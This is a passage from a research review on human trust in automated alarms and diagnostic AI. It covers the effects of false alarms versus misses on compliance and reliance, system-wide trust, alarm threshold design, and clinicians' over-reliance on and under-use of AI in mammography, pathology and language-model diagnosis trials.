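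The prediction also doesn't require two attitudes. In 2004 Meyer described compliance and reliance as two forms of response. An operator who only estimated how often alarms and silences were correct would respond in both ways without trusting or distrusting anything.

### One trust in the whole aid

On the rival account, an operator has a single level of trust in the aid, and every error they notice lowers it. Misses should then reduce compliance with alarms too, and false alarms should make operators uneasy when the aid is silent.

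The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a single trust can produce what looks like evidence for two. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 10, and operators start checking the gauges themselves once it drops below 9, but hesitate over alarms only once it drops below 5. Misses that lower trust to 7 will then reduce only reliance on silence, while false alarms that lower it to 4 will reduce both reliance on silence and compliance with alarms. However, a single trust cannot easily produce a crossing, in which false alarms reduce compliance more than misses do, and misses reduce reliance on silence more than false alarms do.

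Stephen Rice and colleagues looked for such patterns in a task where an aid gave a recommendation and people then judged whether an image contained an enemy target. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four models and concluded that only one with several processes could explain the results. In a journal article the same year, Rice reported that both kinds of error reduced both behaviours, but that each kind had its larger effect on the behaviour Meyer would expect. This difference is evidence against a single trust, while the smaller effects on the other behaviour suggest that operators also form some general opinion of the aid. Sanchez, using a simulated farm vehicle with a collision warning, likewise found that the two kinds of error affected reliance differently, depending on whether the alarm was sounding.

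### Are false alarms worse?

Other experiments suggested that false alarms do the wider damage. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and monitor four gauges with the help of an alarm. Misses affected only how much pilots relied on the alarm's silence, whereas false alarms appeared to affect both that and how they responded when it sounded. But pilots typically encountered only two or three errors of one kind, and the measure of their performance on other tasks was not very sensitive. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking and found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other work.

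Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a stronger test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a widely cited 2007 article. Their 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. All 32 errors were false alarms for one of these imperfect aids and misses for the other. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed them after each trial whether they had been right.

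| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarms that were right** | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| **Silences that were right** | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| **Seconds to respond when the alarm was true** | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| **Tracking error before any alarm or fault** | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| **Sensitivity to faults (d′)** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

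(Dixon and colleagues' text gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, which contradicts their conclusion that the perfect aid helped.)

Misses did not harm compliance, since students responded to the miss-prone aid's alarms as fast as to the perfect aid's. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid responded more slowly and detected faults less well than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones, so the cry-wolf effect here consisted mainly of double-checking alarms rather than ignoring them.

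More surprisingly, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target much worse than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They could have ignored it until an alarm sounded, since their aid never missed a fault. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance on silence. They suggested that so many alarms may have been distracting in themselves, that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and so lower trust in the aid generally, or that students read the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm.

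The possibility that students were preparing for alarms deserves more weight than the researchers gave it. They doubted it because responses became slower, not faster. But the aid sounded on nine trials in ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and the tracking measure covered the seconds before that. Students did not yet know whether the aid would sound, so looking at the gauge need not mean that they distrusted its silence. A student who expects an alarm that will be false almost half the time has good reason to look early. The tracking result held for trials on which the aid stayed silent, but each student had only eight of these and could not tell in advance which they would be.

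In the students' final answers, unlike in their tracking, misses mainly reduced agreement with the aid's silences and false alarms mainly reduced agreement with its alarms, as Meyer's proposal predicts. The students accepted 82% of the miss-prone aid's correct silences, compared with 92% for the false-alarm-prone aid and 93% for the perfect aid. They agreed with 93% of the false-alarm-prone aid's true alarms and 100% of the miss-prone aid's.

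#### Why aids that never miss are a poor test

When an aid makes only one kind of error, one of its predictive values is always 100%. The miss-prone aid's alarms were always right, however many faults it missed, and the students knew this. They had no reason to hesitate to respond to an alarm, so misses had little chance to reduce compliance.

The false-alarm-prone aid's silences were just as certain, but students could not confirm this as easily. A person can confirm an alarm with one glance at the gauge but has to keep looking to confirm that silence is safe. An aid that never misses but is only 60% accurate also has to sound almost constantly, so those students had few silences to learn from. The design could therefore make false alarms look more harmful than misses even if people weighed both errors equally.

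### Aids that make both kinds of error

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, avoided these extremes. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits. Before each image, a red or green cue indicated "threat" or "no threat". For two groups, green cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time while red cues stayed at 90%. For the other two, red cues were right 75% or 95% of the time while green cues stayed at 90%. Students also judged images without cues, so the researchers could measure how far each cue moved their criterion:

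compliance = criterion without a cue − criterion after "threat"

reliance on silence = criterion after "no threat" − criterion without a cue

The reliability of the green cues made no detectable difference to how students responded to red cues, but the reliability of the red cues affected how they responded to green ones. When red cues were right 75% of the time, students did not measurably rely on green cues, even though green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. With an unaided d′ of about 1, they should have moved their criterion by about 2.2 (ln 9 ÷ 1) after a green cue, however reliable the red cues were.

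So extreme designs cannot fully explain the asymmetry. The greater visibility of false alarms cannot either, since both cues were equally visible and students received feedback after every image. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid first affects their reliance on its silence. The word "threat" might have given students a reason to fear misses more, but the scoring did not, because both errors lost them 10 points.

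Wiczorek and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for two related kinds of trust. But a single trust could also produce them if reliance on silence is more fragile than compliance, as in the example with a scale from 0 to 10. The analysis covers only the effect of each predictive value on the behaviour it should not influence, so it cannot reveal a crossing. With 15 students in each group, it could also have failed to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance.

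Whether reliance on silence is more fragile than compliance with alarms depends on how one counts errors. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, compliance fell by about a quarter when the positive predictive value dropped from 0.9 to 0.7. Reliance on silence fell by as much when the negative predictive value dropped only from 0.98 to 0.93. But the share of wrong alarms had tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences had risen by a factor of 3.5, from 2% to 7%. People may respond to proportional growth in errors in much the same way for both.

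#### Checking again

Operators who can check an aid have a third option besides obeying or ignoring it. In Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students could give up 2 points to look at an image again. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so for a student who would otherwise follow the cue, a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. One aid had positive and negative predictive values of 0.8, another had a positive predictive value of 0.6, and a third had a negative predictive value of 0.6. Half the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue.

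Students checked more often when they thought they were screening for cancer. The false-alarm-prone aid prompted the most checking in the cancer task and the least in the sorting task. Wiczorek and Meyer interpret this as a sign that false alarms reduce reliance on "no target" cues when risk is high. But that requires the effect of the aid's errors to depend on both the type of cue and the risk, and the test for this combined effect was not significant. The simpler prediction that people would check whichever cue was less reliable also had no significant support. The clearest finding is that students checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when both were equally reliable, which fits a fear of missing something better than a special sensitivity to false alarms.

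#### Two results without the asymmetry

In a baggage-screening experiment in her doctoral thesis, Bartlett gave participants a 95% reliable aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. She also used points to make them more or less willing to report a target, to test whether people prefer an aid whose bias matches their own. False alarms did not harm performance more than misses did, and the participants' own bias did not matter. According to the published version, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, people responded faster to bags containing a target when the aid was miss-prone. Meyer's account would predict this, because a miss-prone aid's alarms are nearly always right. An aid that errs once in 20 cases may produce too few false alarms for people to resent them, so the result limits the earlier findings more than it contradicts them.

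In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made false alarms and misses equally noticeable in a simulation where 68 people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Both kinds of error lowered reported trust by similar amounts. However, people complied more with the alarms of the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the false-alarm-prone one. A single kind of trust cannot easily explain this crossed pattern. The result does not rule out smaller effects of each error on the other behaviour, and testing for those would require a comparison with an aid that made no errors.

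The drone study also fits poorly with the idea of two trusts. False alarms and misses lowered reported trust equally but had different effects on behaviour, so the ratings did not capture whatever made people treat alarms and silences differently. The cause might be two separate attitudes that the questionnaire did not detect, or simply people's estimates of how often each signal was right. Chancey and colleagues found that trust played a role only in the effect of false alarms on compliance, so their results also identify no attitude that explains reliance on silence.

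### Distrust that spreads between aids

If people have a single level of trust in everything an aid reports, that trust might also cover several aids on the same panel. Rice's group calls this system-wide trust. With component-specific trust, people judge each aid by its own record. Keller and Rice (2010), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with its own aid, while tracking a target. The two aids could differ in reliability, but people tended to treat them as a unit, so an unreliable aid reduced their use of a perfect one.

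With only two aids, the bad one makes up half the system. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one that missed faults, and removed the tracking task, but distrust still spread. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) tested seven perfect aids and one that was 70% reliable. Both kinds of error reduced people's use of the perfect aids, and false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence more than misses did. If people had averaged the eight aids, they would have treated each as 96% reliable. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026), Jackson found a similar spread from an unreliable drone to a perfectly reliable one.

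Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 people online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. They trusted the autopilot, flaps and landing gear less than people who imagined an uneventful flight. Another 120 people responded similarly to a rental car with a faulty fuel warning. These results are weaker evidence of a bias than the gauge experiments, because a false deployment may be a sign of poor maintenance, which would affect the rest of the aircraft too. The participants also had no other information about the other devices, whereas people watching gauges could learn each aid's record.

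Distrust can stay within one component, as it did in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant. Perhaps people judge machines separately when they do different jobs, but judge similar aids together because remembering which one is faulty takes effort.

### Setting the threshold

The designer of an alarm chooses how strong the evidence must be before the alarm sounds. Designers usually prefer false alarms to misses. For example, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, explain that systems for finding underwater mines have lenient thresholds to reduce the risk of missing one. Designers face the same choice with trains that detect people on the track. A false alarm there may cause only a delay, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025).

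When faults are rare, most alarms are often false even at a very strict threshold, as Getty, Swets and colleagues observed in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995). A lenient threshold adds many more false alarms. The table shows three thresholds for the same detector, again with 50 faults in 1,000 cases. The last column assumes that operators cannot check alarms and that they use probability matching, so the share of alarms they act on equals the share that are right.

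| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right | Faults acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** | 49 | 285 | 15% | 99.8% | 7 |
| **Middle** | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99.4% | 14 |
| **Strict** | 30 | 10 | 75% | 97.9% | 22 |

Operators like these act on three times as many faults with the strict alarm as with the lenient one, although the strict alarm misses 20 faults and the lenient one misses only 1. A designer who considers only the detector would wrongly expect operators to act on more faults with the lenient alarm.

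If operators can and do check every alarm, the lenient threshold catches the most faults but requires many more checks. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 100 alarms and catches 15 more faults, or about 7 checks per additional fault. Moving from the middle threshold to the lenient one adds 194 alarms and catches 4 more faults, or about 49 checks per additional fault. Making 49 checks could be worthwhile to find a mine, but not to find a fault that a technician will discover the next morning anyway.

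Whether false alarms and misses damage one trust or two affects this calculation. If false alarms reduce only compliance, the harm ends once the operator has dealt with the alarm. If they also make operators watch the gauges while the alarm is silent, a lenient alarm constantly diverts attention from other work, and designers should set it more strictly. Misses also seem to divert attention, judging by the tracking scores with the miss-prone aid, so designers shouldn't simply make the alarm as strict as possible.

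### Graded alarms

With a graded alarm, designers don't have to choose a single threshold. Suppose the detector gives an urgent alarm when the evidence passes the strict threshold and a caution when it passes only the middle one. It gives 40 urgent alarms, of which 30 are right, and 100 cautions, of which 15 are right. It catches the same 45 faults as the middle threshold alone, but operators can act on urgent alarms at once and check the cautions when they have time.

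This works only if people judge the two levels separately. If distrust spreads between levels as it does between gauges, 85 false cautions could make operators slow to respond to urgent alarms. Spain and Bliss offer some reassurance. When their aid showed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence, students looking at clear images reported a target on 77%, 52% and 34% of trials, close to the shares of trials that contained one.

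Spain and Bliss saw a drawback in this, because students also reported more targets that were not there. On trials without a target, they reported one 63% of the time when the aid gave 75% confidence, compared with 36% when they had no aid. But using such advice properly leads to more false alarms. The students were right on about 70% of the trials with 75% confidence, and would have been right on 75% if they had reported a target every time. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the students followed the aid too little on these trials.

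Graded alarms do not guarantee better decisions, since Bartlett's participants used graded judgements no more efficiently than yes/no ones. But those participants had only one task, and the main advantage of a graded alarm may be helping a busy operator decide what to check first.

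## Over-reliance and under-use among doctors using diagnostic AI

Most of the experiments described so far tested students, who had little training in the task and faced few consequences for mistakes. Doctors usually have good evidence of their own, and their mistakes can harm patients. An experienced radiologist reading an X-ray ought to be well placed to reject an AI's bad advice and accept its good advice. Researchers have mostly tested whether doctors reject bad advice, so there is more evidence about over-reliance than about under-use.

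A fair comparison of the two errors requires the share of wrong advice that doctors follow and the share of right advice that they reject. As with the soldier slides, the number of errors of each kind also depends on how often the advice is wrong, which researchers usually set in an experiment.

### Cancers without prompts

One of the first diagnostic aids in breast screening was computer-aided detection (CAD), software that places prompts on a mammogram, or breast X-ray, to mark areas that might be cancer. In a British trial, 50 practitioners read 180 cases with and without a CAD tool. On average, the tool neither improved nor harmed their decisions about which women to recall for further tests. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) then examined what happens when the tool misses a cancer. The researchers chose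 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had failed to mark correctly. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the tool's prompts, and they performed so poorly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts.

| Correct decisions | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers with a correct prompt (10)** | 81% | 90% |
| **Cancers with prompts only in the wrong place (11)** | 53% | 66% |
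| **Cancers with no prompts (9)** | 21% | 46% |
| **Normal cases with prompts (12)** | 92% | 87% |
| **Normal cases with no prompts (18)** | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the tool caught 52% of the cancers, and readers without it caught 68%. The gap was widest for cancers with no prompts, but readers with the tool also seem to have caught fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly and recalled fewer healthy women. Neither of these two overall differences was statistically significant. The pattern looks largely like a shift in criterion. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 1.3 with the tool and 1.5 without it, and the criterion was about 0.6 with it and 0.3 without. The shift in criterion alone would have lowered detection from 68% to about 56%.

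For example, no reader with the tool recalled either of two cancers, but six of the 19 readers without it recalled one and four recalled the other. When Alberdi and colleagues later told six experienced readers where the cancers were, at least two said they could not see them even with a magnifying glass. The readers who recalled these women probably had not seen the cancers either, but were more willing to recall on weak evidence.

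The tool may have caused the shift, but the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. Twelve of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

Readers also had reason to rely on the absence of prompts as a sign that a case was normal. In the earlier trial, the cases without prompts in each set of 60 included only one or two cancers and 6 to 11 normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 cases without prompts were cancers, and nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten readers who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five had found its prompts more useful than before.

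The questionnaire covered the tool's performance, not trust. Alberdi and colleagues inferred from the decisions that readers took the absence of prompts as reassurance. They suggest that readers may have searched less carefully without prompts, or may have noticed something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

An eye-tracking study gives some support to the first. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that, of the cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they used AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The same people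 read with and without AI, so differences between groups cannot explain the fall. However, the gaze data are evidence about attention and do not show how much readers trusted the AI.

### Right suggestions followed by wrong ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists follow an AI's wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the results for these 40 mammograms.

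| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| **Moderate** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Every rating came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how well these radiologists would have done alone. The difference in their performance between right and wrong suggestions therefore combines the benefit of right ones with the harm of wrong ones. A study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to well below that baseline.

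Dratsch and colleagues also asked the radiologists how accurate they thought the AI was and how confident they were in their own ratings. These answers measure two beliefs that are important to the trust view, but they don't measure trust itself.

Doctors may defer to people as readily as to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If doctors do defer equally to both, much of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a plausible second opinion rather than a special attitude to machines.

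The mammography results also contain evidence of under-use. Radiologists gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time even when the suggestion was right. The inexperienced group followed too many wrong suggestions and also rejected too many right ones. They were right on 62% of the mammograms, but would have been right on 70% by copying every suggestion.

### How the rate of wrong advice changes the balance

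In this experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which Sánchez says far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. Suppose that *q* is the share of advice that is wrong, *o* is the share of wrong advice that doctors follow, and *u* is the share of right advice that they reject. Over-reliance then produces more errors than under-use only when

q × o > (1 − q) × u, or equivalently, q > u ÷ (u + o)

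For the inexperienced radiologists, *u* was about 20% and *o* was at most 80%, so the two errors would be equally common if 20% of suggestions were wrong. For the very experienced, they would be equally common if about 25% were wrong. The next table applies their error rates to aids of different quality.

| Errors per 100 mammograms | 30% of advice wrong | 10% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
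| **Inexperienced: after wrong advice** | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| **Inexperienced: despite right advice** | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| **Very experienced: after wrong advice** | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| **Very experienced: despite right advice** | 12 | 16 | 17 |

Over-reliance looks like the bigger problem at the experiment's error rate, but the same behaviour would produce about five times as many errors of under-use as of over-reliance if the aid were wrong 5% of the time.

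Radiologists would probably follow a better aid more often, which would raise *o* and lower *u*, but these figures are calculated as if they would treat it the same way. The table also overstates over-reliance, because radiologists, like the students with the soldier slides, would have made some of the errors that followed wrong advice even without it.

Researchers plant so many errors because they need enough of them to measure how people respond to wrong advice. If 5% of 40 suggestions were wrong, each radiologist would see only two. Studies with a high error rate can measure *o*, but they cannot show that over-reliance is the more common error in a hospital.

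The harm from a diagnostic error depends less on whether the doctor followed the AI than on whether the error was a missed disease or a needless test, so the number of errors alone does not determine the harm. A radiologist can miss a cancer either by relying on an AI that failed to flag it or by dismissing a correct warning, and the patient suffers the same harm.

### Pathologists who changed their minds

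Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI's own errors rather than planted ones. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the AI's estimates on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With its help, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points.

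Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of this threshold can mislead doctors about treatment. Rosbach and colleagues found that in 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert had moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. The expert had been right at first in 38 of these cases and wrong in 29. The researchers count the 38 harmful changes, 7% of the aided estimates, as automation bias. They cite a review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

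The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement. The rate must be higher among the cases where it could have. However, experts might have changed some answers between the two sessions anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI. In the British CAD trial, readers changed their recall decision in roughly 28% of cases between readings with and without the tool, although the tool made no difference on average.

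The 38 and 29 changes are also not counts of over-reliance and under-use, because in the 29 cases experts used good advice well. Under-use would mean that an expert was wrong, the AI was right, and the expert did not change the answer. Rosbach and colleagues do remark that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first answer, whether or not the AI was right.

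The researchers also estimated that the experts' final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first answer and 0.44 to the AI's. With a ten-second limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a piece of information because one has seen it. But if two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, each should get a weight of about one half, which the researchers themselves mention as the general standard for rational use of advice. The experts also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less far. This is better evidence of a bias, but even this might be reasonable if they could not tell which estimate was worse.

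Rosbach and colleagues measured confidence rather than trust. Experts who were more confident in their unaided answers relied on the AI slightly less, as Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence would predict. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

### Doctors and language models

A radiologist can check an image-reading system's prompt by looking at the marked spot, but checking a language model's diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making it. Sánchez suggests that this is why language models have helped doctors less than image-reading systems have, though this remains a hypothesis.

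*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

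These averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. But doctors who spotted an error may have begun to doubt the correct recommendations too, in which case part of the loss would come from under-use. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have with no advice. The researchers inferred deference from the scores, which do not measure trust. A 2026 trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time to test a remedy.

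*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes closer to comparing doctors' opinions of advice with how they responded to it. After physicians saw a biased answer from a model, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, even though they tended to rate the biased answers poorly. Seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. Evidently, doctors were sometimes misled by advice they had a low opinion of. However, the result combines answers that got worse with answers that did not change, and a doctor who ignores bad advice and keeps the same answer has not over-relied on it.

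In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, a sign that the doctors who had access to it under-used it.

Goh and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why access to GPT-4 helped so little. Doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. If poor prompts were the cause, the doctors never received good advice to reject. The trial did not test these explanations, so distrust of GPT-4 is at most an assumption. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in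 which GPT-4 did modestly improve physicians' performance on patient-care tasks.

#### Ranking three models

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for both errors. The study gave three physicians 315 cases with medical images, along with answers from three AI systems. The first was OpenAI's o3 in an "agentic" form, which could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and showed these steps to the user. The second was o3 without the tools, and the third was the older GPT-4o. The physicians ranked the answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The study counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance and a right answer ranked second or third as aversion.

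| | Wrong answers ranked first | Right answers not ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| **o3 with tools** | 23.9% (49) | 4.6% (5) |
| **o3 without tools** | 27.4% (67) | 52.9% (37) |

On these figures, physicians over-relied on both versions at similar rates but rejected far more good advice from the version without tools. However, the ranking method itself produces part of this result, because one answer had to come first in every case. If all three answers were wrong, one still counted as over-reliance, even if the physician would have rejected them all. If two were right, at least one counted as a case of aversion. The 52.9% may mean only that physicians preferred an equally correct answer from the version with tools.

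The counts in brackets also depend on the AI's accuracy. The version with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases, so doctors had about twice as many chances to over-rely on it as to wrongly reject it.

Yan and colleagues tried to measure trust by asking physicians, for each case, which model's reasoning made them willing to trust its competence. Physicians who preferred the reasoning of the version with tools also tended to rank its answer highly, with a correlation of .61. This is much stronger than the average correlation of .15 that Patton and Wickens found between trust and dependence. But the same physician made both judgements about the same answer, and neither was a decision about a patient, so this is weaker evidence that trust shapes reliance than a correlation between trust and what physicians do at work would be.

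### Correct warnings in breast screening

The ScreenTrustCAD trial provides evidence about under-use from real screening. Two radiologists and an AI examined mammograms from 54,991 women, and radiologists then discussed the flagged examinations and decided whom to recall. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. They recalled 57.2% of the women flagged by both radiologists.

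A lower recall rate for the AI's flags is not under-use if more of those flags were harmless. However, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that women recalled because of the AI were more likely to have cancer than women recalled because of one radiologist. This suggests that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags than on each other's. If so, they could have found more cancers with the same number of recalls by accepting more borderline flags from the AI and fewer from each other.

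The comparison uses averages, though, so it does not measure how likely cancer was in the borderline cases. If the AI's flags were a few obvious cancers and many clearly harmless marks, the radiologists could have recalled the right women and still produced these figures. The researchers would need to know how many of the women who were not recalled later turned out to have cancer. Despite the trial's name, these results record what radiologists did, and any distrust of the AI is an inference from that.

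The same trial also raised concern about over-reliance. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the trial's first results suggested that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right. Even so, one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did.

Other evidence of under-use is weaker. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) treat the fact that doctors often override medication alerts as a sign of low trust, but they also describe these alerts as frequent and unspecific. Overriding an alert that is usually wrong may be the right decision, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of under-use.

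### Better results overall

Even if doctors make both errors, AI could improve their work as long as it helps more often than it misleads. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026, tested this on 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for two radiologists without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Those with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

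This evidence about the benefits of AI support is much stronger than the reading experiments' evidence about its harms, but the two are compatible. In the eye-tracking study, prompts reduced detection by 32 percentage points among cancers that the AI had missed. If an AI misses 10% of cancers, a reduction of this size means that readers miss an additional 3.2 of every 100 cancers. They would still find more cancers overall if the AI raised detection among the other 90 by more than 3.6 percentage points. If the AI missed half of the cancers, it would have to raise detection among the rest by more than 32 points. A test set with many AI errors can therefore show a large loss from an aid that would help in ordinary screening.

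MASAI did not show how well the radiologists relied on the AI. Its main results are totals, which do not separate cancers that radiologists missed because the AI did not flag them from cancers they missed despite a correct warning. The totals also do not show how many more cancers the radiologists would have found if they had used the AI ideally. The results include no measure of trust, so they cannot show that well-calibrated trust caused the improvement. The trial also did not assess deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

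The same limit applies to much of the field. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 121 of which reported favourable results. Only 57 measured trust explicitly, 41 of them through self-report. Doctors working with AI can achieve favourable results even if they over-rely on it in some cases and under-use it in others, provided its help outweighs these errors. Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials to detect benefit and seldom make them large enough to detect harm.

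Some harm from reliance may also appear only when doctors work without the AI. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, computer-aided detection raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But among 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before their centres introduced it to 22.4% in the three months after. They may have become less vigilant. The study covered 1,443 procedures but had no comparison group, so a change in patients or a seasonal effect could also explain the fall.

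### Does expertise protect doctors?

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones after wrong suggestions. All three experience groups did about equally well after right suggestions, so experience did not make radiologists reject more good advice. The very experienced were still right 37 percentage points less often when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, even though they could have judged the mammograms themselves.

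The pathology experiment found a more general reduction in reliance. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance was 0.51. After allowing for confidence, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), so the most experienced group scored about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience, which makes the exact figure uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues warn that such independence could also lead experts to neglect accurate advice.

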